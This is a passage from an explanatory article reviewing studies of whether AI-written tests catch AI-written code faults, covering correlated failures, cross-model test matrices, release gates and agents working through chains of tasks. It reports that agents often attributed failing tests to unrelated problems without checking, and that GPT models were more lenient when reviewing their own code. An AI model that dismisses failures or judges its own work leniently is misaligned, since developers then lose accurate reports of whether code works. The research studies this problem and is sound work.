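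If programs *i* and *j* fail *Fᵢ* and *Fⱼ* of *T* tests, and their failures are independent, the number of tests that both should fail is:

*Eᵢⱼ* = *FᵢFⱼ* / *T*

The researchers subtracted this from the observed number of shared failures and divided the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much the number would vary by chance. Suppose two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests. By chance, they would share 1.6 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If they fail the same four tests, the score is (4 − 1.6) / 0.8 = 3.

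The average score was 2.04 on the ten ordinary tests for each problem, and about 66 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of such pairs rose to 72 percent. The score rose partly because there were more edge cases than ordinary tests. Its maximum is the square root of one less than the number of tests, which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for the 21 or so edge cases in a typical problem.

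Shared failures also limited the benefit of voting. A single program was fully correct 88 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for three programs voting together and 91 percent for five. Three programs achieved 43 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and five achieved 44 percent. The table shows how this changed when all the programs in a group had something in common.

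| Programs in the group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |

Some of the faults were more alike than these figures show. The researchers examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. These programs used only overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

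Other shared failures would not produce wrong expected results in tests. Many programs for one problem used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and others ran out of memory in the same way. A model that makes such a mistake in its code could still write a test with the right answer, and that test would reveal the mistake if its input were large enough.

### Hard tests or shared habits

The formula for expected overlap treats all tests as equally hard, so uneven difficulty alone can produce more shared failures than it predicts. Suppose three of ten tests are hard, and two programs each fail two of those three at random. The formula predicts 0.4 shared failures, but the programs would share 1.33 on average even with no connection between their authors. The calculation of how much voting could have gained makes the same assumption, and the 1986 calculation and its repetition also treat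 all inputs as equally hard for any given program.

This is the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, and it probably explains much of the excess. But shared difficulty and a shared mistake aren't always separate explanations. The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) are a hard input largely because so many programmers and models use the circumcircle. Distinguishing between the two explanations doesn't help a developer whose tests miss the fault.

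When choosing who should write the tests, it matters whether programs fail together because of one model's habits or because of a difficulty that all models share, since a different model can avoid only the habits. Comparing pairs of programs from the same model with pairs from different models, on the same problems, gives a rough measure of those habits. On ordinary tests, the average score was 0.36 lower for pairs from different models, compared with an overall average of 2.04. On edge cases, it was 0.78 lower. Most of the overlap therefore remained when the models differed, although using different models had a larger effect on the gain from voting.

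### The 90 percent figure

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 90 percent joint failure between two copies of one model, but its experiment didn't involve code. Pairs of agents were given retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Both agents used Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and the first passed its work to the second. An ordinary program scored the results.

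Of 6,000 tasks, at least one of the two agents failed 2,418, and both failed 2,177 of those, or 90 percent. Both agents failed 36 percent of all the tasks, compared with about 15 percent expected if their failures had been independent. Some of this overlap could have come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent can mislead the second. In another arrangement, where the agents never saw each other's work, both still failed 83 percent of the tasks that at least one failed.

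The researchers then replaced the second agent's model. The table includes the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. A ratio of 1 would mean no association between the two agents' failures.

| Second agent | Both failed, as a share of tasks that either failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90% | 784 |
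| Different model from the same company | 74% | 131 |
| Model from a different company | 79% | 107 |

Using a different model clearly weakened the association, but choosing one from a different company had no reliable further effect. The 74 percent looks better than the 79 percent mainly because the model from the same company was weaker and failed many tasks on its own.

These results can't be applied directly to tests. The tasks came from six generators, and if Mistral Small failed much more often on some kinds of task than on others, two copies would often fail together for that reason alone. The experiment supports the more limited conclusion that a second copy of the same model is a poor source of independent evidence.

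### Changing the model

Judging whether a claim is true resembles checking an expected result more than writing a program does. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge fixed claims, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

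The formula for φ given earlier implies that the share that both accept depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. A different model may lower the correlation but have a higher error rate, which can cancel the benefit. When a developer is choosing a model to write tests, its accuracy therefore matters as well as how different it is.

The evidence is less clear on whether stronger models share fewer errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models. Even their strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, did slightly worse under voting than GPT-OSS alone, with 97 percent fully correct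 compared with 98 percent.

Using a different model doesn't help if the code and its check use the same wrong data. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly separate calculations from a satellite catalogue that both imported one table of status codes. Both calculations interpreted every code the same way, so comparing them could not reveal that the table was wrong. Someone found the error by reading the catalogue's own definitions. The shop would have the same problem if its pricing function and its tests both read the discount threshold from a file that wrongly listed it as $110.

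## Whether a model's tests miss its own faults

Finding that programs fail on the same inputs gives only indirect evidence about tests. A direct measurement would take programs that a model got wrong and compare how often that model's tests and other models' tests miss the faults. Ghanem argues that engineers have to measure this for each pair of builder and verifier. Two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially separate, as standards for critical software require, and still license the same model.

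### What a fair comparison needs

To show that a model is especially blind to its own faults, an experiment has to meet five conditions:

- The faults are ones the models really made. Sion and April had to seed all 46 of their faults because their builder's programs were all correct, and seeded faults don't show which mistakes a model tends to make.
- The test writers don't see the code. Faulty code in view lowers detection, as Konstantinou and colleagues found, so an experimenter who shows the code measures copying as well.
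- Every model writes tests for every model's programs. With only one test writer or one code writer, nobody can separate the effect of the pairing from the ability of the models.
- Each test writer supplies the same number of valid tests. Otherwise a model that writes more usable tests will seem less blind.
- The comparison allows for task difficulty. A model makes most of its mistakes on tasks it finds hard, and its tests for those tasks may miss anybody's faults.

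The experimenters' own software can affect whether a test counts as valid. Sion and April's test runner called every test function without arguments, so tests in a common style that needs arguments failed even on the reference implementation. This explained 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. If one model used that style more than another, the comparison would be unfair. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) similarly warns that, in its own comparison of models from different providers, using a test runner instead of a model to judge every result was not enough to make the comparison neutral.

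Counting only valid tests also leaves out tests that repeat a misreading in the model's own code. For example, a test that expects the shop's $100 order to cost $100 is invalid because it fails on the reference implementation, but it is exactly the kind of test a shared misreading produces. An experimenter therefore also needs to count how often a model's wrong expected results match the wrong output of its own program, and how often they match the wrong output of another model's program.

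### How a better tester can look independent

Suppose two models, A and B, each write programs and tests. A is the better tester, and the faults in its programs are slightly harder to find. Neither model has special trouble finding its own faults. The table shows the miss rates.

| Tests written by | A's faulty programs | B's faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 50% |

A team that uses B for both code and tests has a miss rate of 50 percent. If it switches to A's tests, the rate falls to 20 percent, and the team may credit the improvement to having an independent tester. But a team that uses A for both would see its miss rate rise from 30 to 60 percent if it switched to B's tests.

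Using all four cells avoids this mistake. Let *m*(A, B) be the miss rate of A's tests on B's faults. The extra blindness to one's own faults is then:

*blindness* = ½[*m*(A, A) + *m*(B, B)] − ½[*m*(A, B) + *m*(B, A)]

In the table, both averages are 40 percent, so the difference is zero. Each model appears once as a tester and once as a programmer in each average, so differences in ability cancel. If each model missed an extra 10 percentage points of its own faults, the difference would be 10 points. Differences in ability cancel exactly only if the tester's and programmer's effects on the miss rate are additive. If a better tester instead misses a fixed fraction of what a worse one misses, the experimenter should compare ratios.

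*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gives a real example, though it uses reviews instead of tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, each wrote programs, and each model reviewed both sets. The table shows how many failing programs the reviews fixed, minus how many working ones they broke.

| Reviewer | GPT-5.5's programs | Opus 4.7's programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 − 6 = +15 | 3 − 13 = −10 |
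| Opus 4.7 | 26 − 5 = +21 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

Opus 4.7 was the better reviewer of both models' programs, and GPT-5.5's reviews of Opus's programs did harm. Reviews by the model that wrote the programs gained 7.5 programs on average, compared with 5.5 for reviews by the other model, so there is no sign that either model was worse at reviewing its own work.

### Repairs after a software upgrade

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison for tests. It studies programs that stop working correctly when the language or database they rely on changes. One task involves Python's `sum()` function. Adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999 in Python 3.9 and 1.0 in Python 3.12, which rounds more carefully. A program whose totals must match those already stored in a ledger therefore needs repair after the upgrade, even though it doesn't crash.

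The researchers built 73 tasks from documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the database SQLite. Seven were controls that the upgrade didn't affect. In the main experiment, models repaired a program by filling gaps in a template from a menu of code fragments. A typical task had only about five possible repairs, so the researchers could run all of them on hidden inputs to find which were correct.

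They then asked how many wrong repairs would pass a release gate, an automatic check that decides whether a program may go into use. This gate ran each repair on a few visible inputs and released it if the results met all the task's stated requirements. Every task had at least one typical input, and the researchers added an edge input written from the release note to exercise the documented change. In the `sum()` task, the unrepaired program passed on the typical input but failed on the edge input.

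They also tried inputs from a "blind writer", the low-cost OpenAI model GPT-5.6-luna, which was given the release note and the requirement but no program. The table gives averages over 52 tasks.

| Inputs used by the gate | Wrong repairs released | Correct repairs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Typical only | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Typical and one from the blind writer | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| Typical and up to three from the blind writer | 7.0% | 1.0% |
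| Typical and the researchers' edge input | 6.5% | 1.0% |

One well-chosen input cut the share of wrong repairs released from 0.410 to 0.065. On 15 documented changes the researchers added after first seeing this effect, the share fell from 0.471 to 0.061. The requirements checked were the same throughout, so the gate had failed mainly because its typical inputs didn't exercise what had changed.

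The blind writer was worse at judging results than at choosing inputs. The researchers asked it to mark any input where the old program's output should no longer count as correct, and tried a gate that ignored the marked inputs. It marked 35 of its 176 inputs, and these were disproportionately the ones that revealed the change. Ignoring them raised the share of wrong repairs that the gate released from 7.0 to 15.7 percent, and the gate blocked no fewer correct repairs.

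These percentages depend on which wrong repairs are included. With a set more than three times as large, the edge input lowered the share released from 27.8 to 4.5 percent. The figures differ from the earlier ones because many of the added repairs failed even on typical inputs. The researchers then added wrong repairs that matched the old program's output on the typical inputs. The edge input missed 31 of these 297 repairs, the blind writer's inputs missed 24, and both missed 10. Most of the 31 were wrong elsewhere in the affected range, for example because they used a slightly wrong limit.

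### Models choosing inputs for their own repairs

Four models then chose repairs themselves. Before starting, each wrote up to three inputs of its own, using the same prompt as the blind writer. The table shows how many wrong repairs the gate released in 456 attempts.

| Model | Typical inputs | With the model's own inputs | With the edge input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 80 | 24 |
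| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 47 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49 | 30 | 7 |

The models' own inputs helped all four models, but none of the reductions was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The blind writer's inputs would have done better. When the researchers applied different gates to the models' wrong first attempts, the three weaker models' own inputs let through about a third, while the blind writer's let through 5 to 17 percent.

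This looks like models overlooking their own errors, and Chen and colleagues suggest that when a model misunderstands a release note, its tests usually contain the same misunderstanding. Part of the gap arose because the weaker models wrote fewer usable inputs, with Qwen3-8B producing valid ones for only 30 of the 73 tasks. But even on the tasks where each model had at least one valid input, a gap remained. On those tasks, gpt-oss-20b's own inputs missed 29 percent of its wrong repairs, while the blind writer's missed 2 percent. But the blind writer was also the strongest model in the study, so ability alone could explain this difference.

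The researchers checked every model's repairs with every model's inputs to separate the two explanations. They limited this comparison to the 21 tasks for which each of the four models wrote at least one valid input. Each cell gives the percentage of a model's wrong first attempts that passed on the typical inputs and on those from the model named at the left.

| Inputs written by | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | Qwen3.6-35B's repairs |
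|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.0 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 10.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 40.0 | 15.7 | 21.4 | 23.4 |

The miss rate averages 0.161 in the four cells where a model checked its own repairs and 0.187 in the other twelve, so models were no worse at catching their own wrong repairs than each other's. The ability of the model that wrote the test inputs seems to matter more, since GPT-5.6-luna's inputs missed about 8 percent on average and the other models' missed between 19 and 25 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that their data don't support the idea that a model's tests share its misreading, but they treat this as a hypothesis for a future experiment.

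That caution is justified, because the result depends heavily on GPT-5.6-luna, whose inputs caught all of its own wrong repairs. The comparison reverses among the other three models, which missed an average of 21.5 percent of their own wrong repairs and 15.6 percent of each other's. No other model's inputs missed more of gpt-oss-20b's wrong repairs than its own inputs did, and the same is true of Qwen3.6-35B. In the stage with the hardest menu, the two Qwen models wrote new inputs from a different prompt. These missed about 38 percent of the wrong repairs by the model that wrote them and 33 percent of those by the other Qwen model, although the two models had valid inputs for different numbers of tasks.

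Chance could explain differences of this size. The same model, given the same prompt in separate runs, wrote both the blind writer's inputs and GPT-5.6-luna's "own" inputs. On the same 21 tasks, one set missed 2.9 percent of Qwen3-8B's wrong repairs and the other missed 15.7 percent. Each model had only 30 to 70 wrong first attempts in this comparison, and because it attempted each task eight times, 30 of them could come from as few as four tasks.

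The matrix meets some of the conditions for a fair comparison. The models chose the wrong repairs themselves, though from a list of options, and wrote their test inputs without seeing any program. But the researchers required only one valid input per task, not equal numbers of inputs, and different models chose wrong repairs on different tasks. The researchers also decided on this analysis after seeing the other results.

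The most important limitation is that no model supplied an expected result. Chen and colleagues obtained the correct output for each added input by running the old program on the old version of the software. A model could therefore miss a revealing input, but it could not pair that input with a wrong expected output. In the shop example, a model that chose an input of $100 would have been given the right price. The matrix measures whether models overlook the same inputs, not whether their code and tests share a wrong answer.

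### When the model also supplies the expected results

In a later part of the study, three of the models wrote complete programs, each with one to five test cases and their expected outputs. The researchers sampled four responses for each of the 52 tasks. The table covers the programs that ran without errors on the typical input. The last two columns give the share of wrong programs, first among all of these and then among those that also met the requirements for the typical input and passed the model's own tests.

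| Model | Wrong programs that passed | Correct programs that the model's tests rejected | Wrong before testing | Wrong among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 of 43 | 61 of 94 | 31% | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 10 of 65 | 53 of 109 | 37% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 15 of 23 | 23 of 176 | 12% | 9% |

The two weaker models' tests passed few wrong programs, partly because they rejected so many programs overall. About half or more of these models' correct programs also failed, because the tests' expected outputs were often wrong. GPT-5.6-luna wrote far better tests and far fewer wrong programs, but its tests passed 65 percent of the wrong ones. A pass lowered the chance that its program was faulty only from about 12 to 9 percent.

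Those faults may have been hard for anyone to detect. The researchers' edge input reduced the share of wrong programs released from 51.7 to 11.4 percent for gpt-oss-20b and from 65.3 to 11.3 percent for Qwen3.6-35B, but only from 71.3 to 48.1 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna's 23 wrong programs came from only nine documented changes. The researchers didn't run one model's tests on another's programs here, and each model wrote its program and tests in a single response. The 65 percent could therefore reflect a shared misreading, expected results copied from the program, or faults that were hard for anyone to detect.

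### Evidence for a shared bias

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, a July 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues, describes a "homogenization trap", in which models write tests suited to the kinds of errors models make. The model-generated test suites missed human-written bugs more often than model-written ones. The researchers also recorded the pattern of errors in each faulty program and plotted the patterns using principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements in a few dimensions. The models' errors formed tight clusters, while the human errors were widely scattered.

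If anything, the miss rates suggest that a model's tests are not especially likely to miss its own faults, because the suites missed a smaller share of faults like those that models produce. The human bugs may also have been harder to find. The clusters suggest that models repeat one another's mistakes, but a test that catches one such mistake will probably catch many.

Another of their results fits blindness better. They asked three models (DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models) for 50 tests per programming-contest problem, with expected outputs. Most of the tests were invalid, and the valid ones usually detected fewer than 60 percent of wrong human submissions. Yet model-written solutions passed the generated tests easily. On older problems from the contest site AtCoder, which had published its official tests, the solutions did much better on the generated tests than on the official ones.

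Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that generated tests don't challenge a model's own biases, but weak tests are easy for any program to pass. To establish a bias, they would have had to show that a model's programs passed its own tests more easily than equally good programs from other models did, and they didn't make that comparison.

To remedy this, they had a model study correct and incorrect human submissions before writing scripts to generate test inputs. A correct solution supplied the expected outputs. The resulting suites detected 90.6 percent of the wrong submissions, but they caught every known wrong submission for only about a third of the problems.

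An earlier paper, *CodeBenchGen* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2024), turned code from GitHub into programming exercises. GPT-4 adapted the code and wrote tests, and GPT-3.5 wrote additional tests. To check for bias, the researchers ran both models' programs on both sets of tests. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed.

| Tests written by | GPT-4's programs | GPT-3.5's programs |
|---|---|---|
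| GPT-4 | 46.28 | 39.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.35 | 38.34 |

GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 6.6 points on tests written by GPT-4 and by 3.0 points on tests written by GPT-3.5. On average, 42.3 percent of programs passed tests written by the same model, and 40.5 percent passed tests written by the other model. Xie and colleagues concluded that the tests "may also have self-bias" and used both sets together to reduce it.

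The 1.8-point difference is in the direction we would expect if GPT-4's tests were more likely to miss GPT-4's own faults, but the figures are pass rates for all programs, not miss rates for faulty ones. GPT-4's tests might have been better at distinguishing strong programs from weak ones, which would also have widened its lead. GPT-4 had also adapted the reference solution, and the researchers kept only tests that this solution passed. Where a description was vague, GPT-4's programs may have passed more often because they made the same choices as the reference solution. Both models are now long out of date, so the experiment is mainly useful as an example of how to detect a bias.

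### Same-model tests in real projects

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a study of coding agents, claims that a model's tests repeat its errors. It cites *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which explains how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. *ExecCritic* gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent overlooks this condition, fixes the case with a nonempty list, and then tests only that case. The paper also cautions that writing tests in a separate session doesn't make the errors statistically independent.

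Their results nevertheless include three of the four cells of a two-by-two comparison. The task was to resolve 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from Python projects. A test agent wrote a test for each issue without seeing any attempted repair, and the system accepted the test only if it failed on the original code. A repair agent then had up to five chances to revise its code but could not change the test. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved.

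| Source of tests | Qwen3.5-35B repairs | GPT-5.6 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57.3 | not tried |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3 | 85.7 |
| The benchmark's own tests | 69.4 | 89.7 |

Qwen's tests made its own repairs worse. Tao and colleagues found that most issues never received a test that could distinguish the faulty code from a correct repair, which is a simpler explanation than Qwen being blind to its own faults. Only 22 percent of the issues received a Qwen test that failed on the original code and passed on the correct repair, compared with 88 percent for GPT-5.6. After the researchers trained the Qwen test agent, that share rose to 62 percent, and its tests raised the untrained repair agent's score to 64.1 percent. The same underlying model still wrote both the tests and the code, so better tests were enough to improve the repairs.

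GPT-5.6's tests also helped both models' repairs about equally, raising GPT-5.6's own score by 4.2 points and Qwen's by 4.1. The benchmark's own tests raised both scores by 8.2 points, about twice as much. If GPT-5.6's tests were especially likely to miss its own errors, they should have helped Qwen more. However, a resolved-issue score is only a rough substitute for a miss rate, because it also depends on how well each model uses feedback from the tests.

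### The measurement still missing

Two larger comparisons covered earlier leave the same gap. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from twelve models failed together too often, but they compared programs only with other programs. Haeri and Ghelichi ran tests on programs from three models, but only one model wrote the tests. Huang and colleagues found that models were less misled by their own faulty code than by other code, but the models could see that code.

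None of these experiments measured whether a model's wrong expected results match the output of its own faulty program more often than the output of another model's. There is good evidence that models have difficulty with the same problems and that the test writer's ability is important. But it is still an inference that a model is especially likely to repeat its own mistake in a test it writes without seeing the code, based mainly on its tendency to misread a request the same way in separate sessions.

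Researchers could use existing methods to test whether a model's tests miss its own faults. Several models would each write programs and, in fresh contexts, tests for the same underspecified requests. The researchers would keep the faulty programs and look at the inputs where each one fails. For those inputs, they would compare the expected results from the program's own model with those from the other models. In an experiment on code review, Cuadron and Gupta controlled for difficulty by including, for each wrong implementation, a correct one by the same model for the same request. With that control, a test writer could not appear good at detecting faults merely by rejecting every program on hard tasks.

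## Agents that stop when their own tests pass

Coding agents usually treat a task as finished once their tests pass, and a developer may then assign the next task without checking the last one. Suppose the shop's agent has written `total > 100` and tests that match it. The shop next asks for sales tax and then for loyalty points, and the agent calculates both from `price`. A customer with a $100 order pays too much tax and collects too many points. A test of the tax code will still pass if it calls `price` to get its expected result.

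### Twenty tasks in a row

An agent that gets each task right 95 percent of the time sounds dependable. But if its failures are independent, the chance that it completes 20 tasks without a single one is only 36 percent:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

At 99 percent per task the chance is 82 percent, and at 90 percent it is 12 percent.

An agent can complete more projects than this if its failures are concentrated in some of them. If it succeeds at 99 percent of tasks in half its projects and 91 percent in the other half, it still averages 95 percent per task but completes 48 percent of the projects without a failure. An agent can also repair an earlier mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents don't notice their mistakes through reasoning but often recover because feedback from the environment reveals them.

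Projects can do worse if one mistake makes later tasks harder, or if new work breaks features that were correct. The 95 percent figure may also be too high if it was measured on code that people had written and checked.

### Chains from real projects

Cuadron and Gupta built a benchmark, BOBA-Bench, to measure this. It has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change the developers made, with tests they added at the time. A model turned those tests into a written specification, and the agent saw only the specification, not the tests. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous one. The researchers then ran the hidden tests for that request and the earlier ones, and issued the next request without telling the agent the results.

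Ten agents attempted each chain eight times. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. On average, the agents completed 51 percent of the chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39 percent. Across all attempts, 39 percent had no failure along the way. In the other completed attempts, the agent had repaired its mistakes by the end.

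Difficulty varied greatly between chains. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed to complete 44 chains, and all ten completed another 46. Independent failures would have produced fewer than one chain of each kind.

The paper gives several success and failure rates for single requests, and these rates measure different things. Each range runs from the lowest agent's rate to the highest.

| Rate | What it measures |
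|---|---|
| 95% succeed | Requests taken one at a time |
| 66–84% succeed | All requests in the chains, where success also requires repairing anything that earlier requests left failing |
| 77–89% succeed | The same, but only up to and including the first broken test in each chain |
| 3–6% fail | Requests in chains that had no failure until then |
| 8.6% fail | All requests, counting only new failures |

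Suppose an agent gets request 5 wrong, never repairs it, and does everything else correctly. Requests 5 to 20 all count as failures in the second row, so the agent scores 20 percent. In the last row it has one new failure in 20 requests, or 5 percent.

### What a passing run was worth

The agents ran tests before 97 percent of their submissions, and 8.6 percent of all submissions failed the hidden tests. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed 8.3 percent of the time. They accounted for 59 percent of the failures, which implies that submissions without a passing run failed about 9 percent of the time. A passing run was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the work was correct.

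Testing may still have helped. The agents may have used earlier test runs to find and fix faults, leaving mainly those that their tests couldn't detect. Many of the tests were also not their own. The agents had instructions not to modify tests, and in a sample of 600 submissions from earlier runs, they wrote test files for only 10 percent of the correct submissions and 22 percent of the faulty ones. They often relied on the project's existing suite, which might not cover the new feature at all.

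*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 73 features that ten agents built in two to ten stages. The agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages but completed only 28.5 percent of whole features. When an agent's last test run passed, the new behaviour was correct 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 45.2 percent when the run failed. The agents kept the same conversation throughout, so forgetting earlier work is unlikely to be the main problem. Yet in 94.9 percent of failed stages, they never noticed the error.

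Agents also tended to dismiss failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or older problem, but it had checked this by running the test on the original code in only 23.

In some of the undetected faults, the agent's code and checks seem to share a misreading of the specification. In 239 stages that didn't follow a failed one, the agent's checks covered every stated criterion and passed, but the new behaviour was wrong. Model judges attributed 54 percent of these faults to wrong logic or a misread specification, and 24 percent to missed cases or incomplete work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 faulty programs that agents had submitted for finite element analysis, a method of calculating how structures respond to loads. Of these, 71 shared an error or an unchecked assumption with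 the agent's own reference calculations.

Weak tests do less harm when the code is right, as it was in Sion and April's three small services. They think a strong model and precise specifications may have prevented misreadings shared by the code and the tests.

### Do agents' tests improve their work?

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed how often agents wrote tests while trying to resolve 500 real issues. When asked to write new test files, GPT-5.2 did so for nearly every issue, up from 2.4 percent, but still solved 359. When told not to write any, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 304 issues, down from 317, and processed 49 percent less input text. None of the four models' solve rates changed by a statistically significant amount, though the Kimi result is compatible with a loss of up to 6 percentage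 points.

The agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment measures only what new test files add. Many of those files did little checking, with more statements that printed a value for the agent to read than statements that compared a value with an expected result.

Even a valid test can encourage an agent to stop too soon. In *SWE-Doctor* (2026), an agent received tests from specialised generators. One generator produced tests that failed on the original code and passed on the correct repair for 70 percent of the issues. On those issues, the agent solved only two more than without the generator. The paper's explanation is that an agent may stop at a partial repair that passes the test.

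Continuing to work after a pass doesn't help much either. In *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average after its tests first passed. In one of the two agent frameworks tested, these commands accounted for 42 percent of the cost of those runs, yet in 80 to 87 percent of them the agent submitted the code it already had. Stopping once the same code had passed twice saved 23 percent of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1 percentage point, although the study was too small to rule out a larger loss.

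### Building on an undetected mistake

To see how a mistake affects later work, Cuadron and Gupta compared how often agents failed a request after getting the previous one right and after an undetected failure on it. They counted only the new request's own tests, so the original fault didn't count twice. For three models, they also had the agents attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code. The table shows the failure rates.

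| Model | After a correct request | After an undetected failure | Same requests on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, part of the increase occurred because the requests that followed a failure were harder. The broken code accounts for the remaining 9 to 19 points, though this difference was not statistically significant for Fable 5. When code written by agents had passed the hidden tests, agents did about as well building on it as on the developers' code, with a gap of less than 4 points for every model.

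Agents also damaged their own earlier work. In 44 percent of the chains that failed, the first failure broke something that had worked before, usually a feature from an earlier request. In one chain, GPT-5.6 correctly added three labels that programmers could attach to a function, two of which would register a command even when used alone. The next request was to make the labels work together. In its new conversation, the agent saw that they were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. Its redesign passed all 41 application tests, but the two labels no longer worked alone and stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

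A saved test from the earlier request could have caught this. When the researchers kept the developers' tests for completed requests in the project, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with a clean comparison. An agent's own saved tests might help less, because any that enforce a fault would be kept too.

### Reviews and tests from the specification

A second model could check each change before the agent continues. In Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment, ten models judged 1,090 wrong implementations and their correct counterparts. The models could write and run tests, but their verdicts were right only 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

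Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but it accepted 77 percent of the wrong implementations and rejected 8 percent of the correct ones. If 86 of 1,000 submissions were wrong, as in the chains, it would reject about 20 of the wrong ones and 71 of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40 percent of the wrong implementations, but it rejected 58 percent of the correct ones.

The three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so they seem to have been more lenient towards their own code whether or not it was correct.

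In another experiment, four models wrote test suites from the specification alone. The researchers ran the suites on the developers' correct program and on wrong programs for the same request.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

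These suites failed the correct program (a false alarm) 44 to 70 percent of the time, perhaps because a single wrong expected result makes a whole suite fail.

When a test suite passes a wrong program, the agent can continue on faulty code. GLM-5.2's suites passed 16.5 percent of the wrong programs. Fable 5's suites passed 87 percent of the wrong programs but only 56 percent of the correct ones, so a pass would have made a fault more likely. The same was true of GPT-5.6, whose suites passed 49 percent of the wrong programs and 30 percent of the correct ones. These comparisons are rough because each model had produced wrong programs in only 7 to 20 of the projects.

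### One message from outside

Finally, the researchers tested how much an agent could recover if told only that something was wrong. Whenever tests for the current request or an earlier one failed after the agent's work, they gave it the latest specification again in a new conversation. They told it that external verification had failed, without naming a test or describing the fault, and gave it one chance to make repairs.

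Average completion rose from 51 to 59 percent. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and GPT-5.6 gained 1, and the improvement was statistically significant for seven of the ten agents. In a related test with three models, starting a new conversation without the message didn't help, so the improvement probably came from the information in the message. Successful repairs also seemed to prevent later failures. Fable 5 failed the next request 5.7 percent of the time after a successful repair and 22.7 percent of the time after an unsuccessful one, although the faults it managed to repair may have been less serious.

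The repairs also raised the share of chains in which working code broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the agent. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent had to work out how the code functioned before changing it.

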